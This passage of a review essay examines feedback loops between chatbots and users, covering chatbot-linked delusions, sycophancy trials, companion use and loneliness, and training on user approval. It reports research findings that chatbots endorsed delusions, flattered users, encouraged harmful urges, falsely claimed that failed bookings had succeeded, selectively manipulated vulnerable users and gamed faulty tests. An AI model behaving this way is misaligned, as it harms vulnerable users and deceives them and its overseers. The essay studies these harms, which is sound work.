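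Pierre and colleagues took the relapse as a sign that the chatbot's role might be more coincidental than causal, since delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. But after reading the logs from before her first admission, they concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusion to form. The relapse is a poor test of what would have happened without a chatbot, because the delusion had already formed by then.

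The two accounts can also both be right about different stages of an illness, because a chatbot that plays no part in starting an illness can make it harder to treat. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with substance-induced mania. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he was getting.

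*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* tries to distinguish AI psychosis from psychotic content related to AI in medical records. Among 215,712 patients, the researchers found 73 whose notes described relevant contact with AI. They classified 28 as having AI psychosis, 28 as having psychotic content related to AI, and 17 as having neutral interactions. Raters agreed on 86.1% of cases, so the distinction is usable. The AI psychosis group was younger, with a median age of 27.5 compared with 36.5.

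Those 28 patients are 0.013% of the total, but a case could count only if a clinician had mentioned the chatbot in the notes. The notes also can't show how a patient would have fared without using a chatbot.

### Four paths of influence

Chat logs record who said what first. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from the logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Some belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and others came through media contacts. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if it appeared to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes and fiction. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

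The statistical model has four paths of influence: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each speaker to their own later messages. Every message that endorses a delusion gives a push along two of these paths, and each push then fades. For a user's message number $t$, the log-odds of endorsing a delusion are

$$\log\frac{P_t}{1-P_t} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{bot}}\,z^{\text{bot}}_t + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z^{\text{self}}_t$$

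Here $\alpha$ sets how often the user endorses delusions when nothing delusional has come before, and each $z$ is the influence that has built up along one path. It follows the rule

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the number of new endorsing messages on that path since the user's previous turn. A high $\beta$ means a strong push, and a high $\lambda$ means that it fades fast. If another endorsing message arrives before the last push has faded, the two add up. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages, and every $z$ goes back to zero when a new conversation starts.

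A single endorsing message therefore adds $\beta e^{-\lambda k}$ to the log-odds that the $k$th later message by the speaker it influences is also endorsing. The last three columns of the table use this formula to convert the fitted values into the factor by which one endorsing message multiplies the odds of another.

| Path | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | Next turn | Second turn | Third turn |
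|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

When nothing delusional has yet appeared in a conversation, the typical chatbot in this sample endorses a delusion in about 7% of its messages and the typical user in about 5%. One endorsing message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion to 21%, while one from the chatbot raises the chance for the user's next message only to 8%.

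The user's influence is stronger at first but fades faster, so the chatbot's eventually overtakes it. The two are equal when

$$5.68\,e^{-1.51k} = 1.25\,e^{-0.86k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(5.68/1.25)}{1.51-0.86} \approx 2.3$$

The user's influence is still slightly larger on the second turn, and the chatbot's is larger from the third turn on.

That crossover makes little difference because both effects are small by the third turn, when the chatbot's message raises the odds by 10% and the user's by 6%. Added up over all later turns, one endorsing message from a user still has a larger effect on the chatbot (about 1.6 units of log-odds) than one from the chatbot has on the user (about 0.9). But chatbots in these logs endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did, so their average influence across the real conversations was larger, at 0.38 units compared with 0.24 for users, although the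 margins of error overlap.

The chatbot's influence on itself had by far the largest average, at 1.09 units. A chatbot generates each reply from a text that includes its own earlier replies, and it tends to stay consistent with them. Based on the fitted values, after a long unbroken run of endorsing replies, this influence alone gives the typical chatbot about an 80% chance of endorsing the delusion again, even if the user has stopped. A user on an equally long run has about a 50% chance of continuing if the chatbot has not been endorsing the delusion, and about 72% if it has.

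Self-consistency would explain why Gemini gave a sceptical answer about Allan Brooks's theory in a fresh conversation but a supportive one when continuing an excerpt from his ChatGPT logs. The delusional replies already in the text seem to have mattered more than which company's model wrote the next one. If so, chatbots need training to recover from their own bad answers as well as to respond well to a user's delusional messages.

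### The one-way test

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots only reflect users' delusions by refitting the model without the path from chatbot to user. If chatbots only reflect delusions, the refitted model should predict a user's next message from their earlier ones as well as the original model did.

The model without a path from the chatbot's messages to the user's fit the data worse than the model with it. The test statistic, twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, was 2,988. If the removed path had no effect, a value above 16 would occur about once in a thousand tests. The chatbot's messages clearly carry some information about what the user will write next.

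The amount of information is small, however. Averaged over 180,921 user messages, the improvement is equivalent to giving each correct label about 0.8% more probability. Even a faint signal is statistically detectable with that many messages, so the result is strong evidence that the path exists but much weaker evidence that it has a large effect.

This evidence also does not show causation. Economists call it Granger causality, which means that past values of one series improve predictions of another, even after accounting for the second series' own past. A third factor could produce the same pattern. Suppose a user spends an hour on a delusional theory about the universe and then asks for a recipe. Both the user and the chatbot will endorse the delusion for an hour and then stop. The chatbot's recent messages would help predict the user's next one only because they reveal the current topic.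 Sleep loss or a developing manic episode could have a similar effect over a longer period. An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would mean trying to make people delusional, which Mehta and colleagues rightly rule out.

The labels are another weak point. Human raters agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the labelling model marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of three human raters agreed 67% of the time. The model also saw the three preceding messages, and whether a user's "yes, exactly" counts as delusional depends on what the chatbot has just written. Some of the measured influence could therefore come from the labelling. The labels also describe only what users wrote, which may not reflect how firmly they believed it.

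All 19 people had severe episodes and volunteered their logs to a study of chatbot harms. Someone whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea would have had little reason to take part. The model behind the estimates also has no term for a chatbot that disagrees. The estimates therefore describe how conversations that went wrong unfolded, but not how often conversations go wrong or what happens to a typical user. Most of the participants whose chatbot is known used GPT-4o.

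### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Researchers can safely study a milder influence on volunteers. They fix the manner of each version of the chatbot in advance and assign people to versions at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from the chatbot. This tests the AI's effect on the user more cleanly than any chat log can. It also deliberately removes part of the feedback loop, because users can no longer make the chatbot more flattering by responding well to flattery.

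The approach predates the current worry about chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Glickman and Sharot in which people's judgements shifted after they used biased AI systems other than chatbots.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on flattery over time. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, each 7 to 20 turns long. The researchers chose topics in which someone was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy agreement could do harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which leaned towards flattery without any instruction, so the neutral version needed a second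 step to remove validating language.

Four shorter studies accompanied the trial. In one, 228 people said what support they wanted from whom, and they valued understanding and reassurance much more from friends and family than from AI. In another, 391 people talked to either a flattering or a neutral chatbot about a real problem. The flattering one scored higher on understanding and reassurance, but no higher on practical information.

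The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small.

| Outcome | When measured | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative | After one chat | +0.18 |
| Feeling of having talked about the problem enough | After one chat | +0.26 |
| Leaning towards AI over close people for advice | Over three weeks | +0.19 |
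| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Over three weeks | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | Over three weeks | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | After three weeks | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Intellectual humility | After three weeks | +0.01 (not significant) |

A difference of 0.2 is hard to see in any one person. If you picked one user of each chatbot at random, the user of the flattering one would be less satisfied with their social life about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery made no difference. On the seven-point scale, users of the flattering chatbot averaged 5.51 and users of the other averaged 5.70. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so it needs replication more than the advice result does.

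The researchers attribute the drop in social satisfaction to people judging their friends against the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and its size statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. This explanation is plausible. However, the researchers could randomise flattery but not how understood people felt, so people who were already growing unhappy with their friends might also have warmed to the chatbot.

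Users felt more understood each week, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so they could not have learned more about each user over time. The change must have been in the users, or in how they used the chatbot.

### Where the experiments disagree

Users of the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. In the mathematical model of belief, by contrast, a flattering chatbot can raise a user's confidence round after round.

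The trial's design probably explains much of the difference. Participants chose a topic from a list of 16 for each session, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions, whereas Brooks spent three weeks on one idea with one chatbot. The trial is evidence against the claim that flattering AI makes its users more certain in general, but it hardly tested whether a single belief becomes entrenched.

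Findings also differ on how flattery affects quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in a further study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim's group found that one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side.

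The two groups measured different things, and the choice of comparison may matter too. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality, and they argue that comparisons with a challenging chatbot mix two effects, the harm from being agreed with and the benefit of being questioned. In their own data, users of the flattering chatbot were more certain than users of the challenging one but did not differ in certainty from users of the neutral one. Someone who compared flattery only with challenge could have blamed flattery for a difference that came mostly from the challenge.

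It is also unclear whether flattery isolates people. After one flattering conversation, people felt less need to discuss the problem with anyone else. In a spiral, that would cut them off from independent evidence. But over three weeks, people who used the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one. They may still have told their friends less, which measuring time together would not show.

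The last of the five studies tested the opposite link, from the user's reaction back to the AI. Five hundred people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with about a third if people had no preference. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. The trial was brief, but many people choose a product on about that much evidence. Where users can pick a chatbot's personality, many would restore the flattery that a developer had removed.

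### Heavy use and loneliness

A chatbot might also change its user in ways other than flattery. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The trial varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what kind of conversation they had, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and time with real people. These assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

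That last result could reflect harm from heavy use, but lonely people may well spend longer with a chatbot in the first place. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants decide how long to use it, so the finding can't separate the two effects. Both could be present, which would create a feedback loop.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months to test whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness, loneliness predicts later chatbot use, or both. With a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. One interpretation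 is that chatbot use affects a passing feeling of isolation more than someone's underlying social ties. Another is that a single question is noisy and the first result won't replicate. A study using only one of the two measures would have reported a one-way effect.

A chatbot's effect also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes an experiment in which Li, Folk and colleagues compared daily texting with a highly supportive chatbot to daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more. A chatbot could therefore make someone feel better than an evening alone would, but still leave them worse off than an evening with other people.

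The trials have found little effect on mood. In the three-week study, flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this fits other trials of similar length, including a 2025 study by Kirk and colleagues on different doses of relationship-seeking AI. The choice of chatbot did, however, affect how participants felt about their friends.

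### Companion users after they stop

Unlike these trials, *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed people after they stopped using the chatbot. The researchers recruited 102 people who already used role-play companions, chatbots that keep up a fictional character, and gave them a platform modelled on Character.ai. For seven days, participants chatted with characters of their choice and reported their mood three times a day. They then stayed off the platform for seven days. They filled in a standard depression questionnaire at the start and at the end of each week.

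Deng and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and anxiety. Mood rose during the daily sessions, which took only about ten minutes, and the rise was statistically significant in three of the groups. Depression scores also fell over the first week in two of the more distressed groups, but in one of these, labelled Mild Distress, they rose again in the week without the companion. The researchers present this as short-term relief that hides a longer-term decline.

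The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The Mild Distress group had only ten people. The paper reports a test statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040 for the rebound, but a statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which is far from significant. The earlier improvement also has a simpler explanation. Deng and colleagues formed the groups partly from the first depression scores, and people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time regardless of what they do in between. The study had no comparison group without a companion, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to this. Even if the rebound is real, losing a pleasant companion could have caused it just as easily as having used one.

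The loop is easier to see in Deng and colleagues' interviews with 16 other users. One participant vented to a harsh character and got increasingly hostile replies, which made them angrier. They said the character stayed in their head and they became blunter with people who crossed a line. Another felt comforted while chatting, then noticed that they preferred talking to the character over talking to people and felt bad about it.

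The diary study also suggests that scanning for harmful content is a poor way to find people at risk. An automatic filter flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group, mostly for violence and harassment, and no more than 12% in any of the distressed groups. Much of the flagged content was probably play, such as a fight scene with an anime villain.

Deng and colleagues found that distressed users had less stable moods during the week, and Dohnány and colleagues expect vulnerable people to be affected most. In their three-week trial, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that flattery had a larger effect on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. But these are ordinary differences between people. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition, and a sample of 1,364 that matches the general population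 will include very few people with psychosis. The experiments therefore include almost none of the people for whom clinicians most fear a loop, and the evidence about them still comes from case reports and 19 sets of chat logs.

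## What happens when users' reactions train the model

Unlike the chatbots in the three-week flattery trial, commercial chatbots change in response to their users. Developers use thumbs-ups, emoji reactions and usage figures to train or choose the next version. But each reaction comes from someone the chatbot has just influenced, so a chatbot can get approval by influencing users as well as by being useful to them.

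### From a thumbs-up to a reward

During training, a model writes replies that no user has ever seen, so a developer who wants to reward approval has to predict it. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a language model on logs of real conversations to read a conversation $x$ and a reply $y$ and return a number $u(x,y)$. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up is then $\sigma(u(x,y))$, and each training example adds a penalty of

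$$-\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if not. The fitted predictor can score any reply, so it can serve as a reward. The team built similar predictors for other reactions, including whether the user writes again within ten minutes.

Meta decided against using predictors of users' thumbs-up reactions as the direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictors scored flattery highly. Users also often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only to the final answer, so the predictors learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. Meta instead used the predictors only to help rank several candidate replies, so that the model could learn from the best.

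Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies, and the model could game that too. For the twelfth version, a reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual range. But in a seven-day test, the new version reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. That rule is designed to protect engagement, the project's goal, so it would not flag a version that raised engagement by making people dependent.

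### Helping users, changing them and losing them

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are sceptical and approve of 40% of its replies, while the other half are trusting and approve of 80%. The average approval rate is 60%. Better replies could raise it to 70%. The average would also reach 70% if the chatbot turned half of the sceptics into trusting users, or if two-thirds of the sceptics stopped using it and the remaining users approved of replies at the same rates as before.

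Meta's measure of engagement depth has this weakness. Nie and colleagues calculate it only among people who used the product during the test week, so it can rise because light users have left. They also report engagement breadth, which counts everyone in the test and would fall if people left. A developer can therefore detect lost users by keeping them in the count. Users whom the product has changed are harder to detect, because they still use it and say they are satisfied.

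A model doesn't have to plan any of this. Training makes the kinds of reply that users approve of more likely, whatever their reasons for approving. If different users approve of different things, the model can also learn to tell those users apart and treat them differently.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used experiments with simulated users to show how harmful the result can be. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The researchers then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good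 or bad rather than from pairs. The updated chatbot talked to new simulated users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes an urge, such as gambling, drinking or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
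| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | The user asks a slanted question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever. The group got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

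These experiments can't show how often real users reward such replies, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails and an advice setting where harmful actions lead to good experiences. The experiments do show that safety training did not stop the chatbot from learning these strategies when simulated users rewarded them.

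These results are stronger evidence that training can teach a chatbot to exploit users than that it can teach one to change them. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot wrote only one reply per conversation, so training could not reward a gradual change in the user. The advice setting came closer, because the chatbot's reply affected what the user did, which then affected the next rating. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training on these was too unstable to produce more harm than training on short conversations.

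### The vulnerable 2%

Williams and colleagues then ran the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Each user had a short profile like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when vulnerable users made up just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their urges while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

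Some simple arithmetic explains why such a small group matters. Say that encouraging a harmful urge gains $g$ rating points with a vulnerable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. A chatbot that can't tell them apart gains on average only if

$$0.02\,g > 0.98\,l$$

so the gain has to be at least 49 times the loss. A chatbot that can tell them apart profits from any gain at all, because it doesn't have to offend the other 98%. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that a sensible majority would otherwise give a vulnerable minority.

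The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When both groups started with identical messages, the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Deleting sensitive traits from a chatbot's memory would therefore not reliably prevent targeting, and a chatbot that misidentifies users also harms some who never rewarded the behaviour.

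Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. Asking the chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before replying didn't prevent the harm. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

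### Safety data and filters

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. The harmful behaviour barely fell, even when this data made up 75% of the total, but the benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the chatbot was getting safer.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced harm, although none of the four filter versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely saying that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

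The filter had two weaknesses. In the booking and advice settings, it missed subtle manipulation, even though for bookings it was given the failed tool calls and instructed to treat hiding an error as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. A filter that is better at detecting manipulation would help with the first weakness. The second is harder to fix, because training on replies that each pass the filter can still make the chatbot harmful.

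Some users also rate answers in bad faith. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

### A replication with readable instructions

Two years later, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) repeated the targeting experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether the new streetlights were there to watch them. A summary of each user's past conversations showed whether they were trusting or sceptical. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users sensible answers. Reinforcement learning again produced a chatbot that treated the two groups differently, and its written reasoning rarely explained why.

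They also tried leaving the model's weights unchanged. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation, and kept the versions that earned more reward. The chatbot learned the same targeting, but the strategy was now written in the prompt in plain English. Deleting those passages reduced the harmful agreement and improved the chatbot's score on the intended goal.

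Biddulph and Carroll gave the remedy some help. They told most of the prompt-writing models to look for ways to exploit the reward, because the models otherwise seemed to avoid doing so, and they told the model that cleaned up the prompt which exploit to delete. In two of the three settings they tested, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so developers would have a reason to keep training the weights. Rewriting prompts may be more useful as a preliminary check. Before training a model on a new feedback signal, a developer could rewrite prompts against that signal and read the results to see what it rewards.

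### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

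Giving users' thumbs-ups more weight in the reward can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If thumbs-ups make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering reply scores 0.14 lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to reinforce it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. The small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on those results, and later called that decision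 wrong.

The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just added thumbs-ups to the reward. If users overrate flattery in the feedback used for training, they will overrate it in the trial too. The testers' unease was useful because it didn't come from user approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose between personalities. The second account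 added that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when the user data look good, that sycophancy tests are becoming part of the release process, and that some updates will first go to volunteers.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs-ups contributed. Restoring the old version did not end the wider problem. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both began their spirals in May, after the withdrawal, and the version of GPT-4o in the three-week trial tended to flatter without being instructed to.

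### How training magnifies a small bias

Later work explains why feedback with only a modest bias can make a model much more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the usual form of training, which raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's chance of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

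$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. If every reply that agrees with a user's mistake scores $\Delta$ more than every reply that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. A model that started by agreeing 20% of the time would agree 40% of the time at $\beta\Delta=1$ and 65% of the time at $\beta\Delta=2$. The bias in the ratings stays the same while the behaviour keeps moving.

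Real replies vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreeing with a user's mistaken belief scores higher on average than correcting it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing higher-scoring replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions but less sycophantic on the rest, so human feedback does not always encourage flattery.

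One conjecture is that the bias toward agreeing with users is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. An outside rater may not share the mistake. If so, thumbs-ups from users are a riskier training signal than the paid ratings they supplement. The conjecture is plausible but still needs a direct test.

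Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the simple case above, the penalty is $\Delta$. But applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the error, and a model trained to score well may learn to evade it. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy the model already had before this stage.

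### Loops that need no retraining

Companies can also pick replies by predicted approval without changing the model. A common method is to generate $N$ candidate replies and send the one with the highest reward. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being flattering, and flattering candidates always score best, the user gets a flattering reply with probability $1-0.9^N$, which is 57% for eight candidates and 81% for sixteen. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three places where a system can exploit errors in its score: the weights, the selection of replies, and text that persists between tasks, such as a prompt.

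The text that a model reads before it writes, called its context, can include a record of earlier feedback. For example, an AI agent might write a charity's weekly newsletter and keep notes on how many people opened each issue. If an alarming subject line does well, the agent makes the next one more alarming and adds the readers' response to its notes. The agent's weights never change, so a fresh copy without the notes would write as calmly as the original did at first. Pan and colleagues studied these loops in 2024 and called them *in-context reward hacking*.

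*COBALT* (2026) tests the same weakness in programming. The models received feedback from faulty tests and could revise only their own code. Even the latest models adapted to the incorrect feedback in many cases. Having a model check its own work isn't a dependable fix, since *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, traces in-context reward hacking to loops in which the same model writes and judges the answers.

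A chatbot's memory of a particular user is the nearest equivalent of the newsletter's notes. OpenAI wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. This loop is easier to reverse than retraining, because deleting the memory removes what the model learned from it. But it's easier to miss, because a developer who tests the model without any user's memory won't see it.

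### When a model changes its own training data

Retraining moves the loop from one user to a whole population. The current model affects how people behave, and the developer trains the next model on data about that behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) set out the mathematics of this situation. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the thing it predicts.

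Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce while that model is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on a piece of data $z$, ordinary retraining chooses

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Each round of retraining picks the best model for people as they behaved under the previous model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best one for the data it generates, so retraining no longer changes it. The *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest loss after people have reacted to it.

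For a small example, suppose people new to chatbots want one reassuring sentence per reply, and each sentence they get used to makes them want $e$ more. The developer measures what users want now and trains the next model to provide it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + e\,\theta_t$$

| Retraining round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e=0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| $e=1.5$ | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | 13.19 |

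With $e=0.5$, the estimate settles at 2, and each round halves the remaining distance. If $e$ is above 1, each increase causes a larger one and the estimate grows without limit. If $e$ is exactly 1, the estimate keeps rising by one sentence per round. Real people would presumably lose patience at some point, but the developer could do a lot of damage before then.

The sensitivity $e$ measures how strongly people react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if $e is low enough and the loss has a smooth bowl shape. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's retraining loop will settle.

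Meta's records show that the data shift between rounds. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 picked the preferred reply in live test chats 61% of the time for that batch, but only 50 to 51% for three later batches, which is about chance. The preferences came from paid annotators and the product was changing over the same months, so the drop doesn't show that the chatbot changed its users.

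### A stable loop can be a bad one

When $e=0.5$, the loop settles where the model provides exactly as much reassurance as its users want. The developer sees no remaining error, even though users now want twice as much reassurance as before they used the chatbot. Whether the old want or the new one should count is a question about values, and measuring prediction error can't settle it. A stable loop can also be bad by the developer's own measure.

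Suppose $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is how much explanation a chatbot gives with its answers. Explanations cost the reader time, worth $\tfrac12\theta^2$. They bring a benefit of $\theta z$, where $z$ is how much people have learned to make of explanations, and people learn this by getting them, so that $z=0.75\,\theta$. The net benefit after people have adapted is

$$0.75\,\theta^2 - 0.5\,\theta^2 = 0.25\,\theta^2$$

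which is highest with full explanations, at $\theta=1$. Retraining, however, treats today's $z$ as fixed. At $\theta=1$ the data show $z=0.75$, and the best response to that is to cut explanations to 0.75. On the old data the change looks like an improvement, from 0.25 to 0.28. Then people get less practice, $z$ falls to 0.56, and the real benefit drops to 0.14. The next retraining cuts explanations again, and they eventually vanish. The loop settles at zero benefit, the worst outcome available, and every step towards it looked like progress in an offline test.

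The numbers are invented, but the mathematics follows a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), where retraining settles at the point with the *highest* loss. That paper also gives examples of stable points that are arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together, and *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that these include reasonably low sensitivity. So retraining on users' reactions is fairly safe when the model barely affects its users. That assumption is in doubt for a chatbot that people consult every day about their beliefs and relationships.

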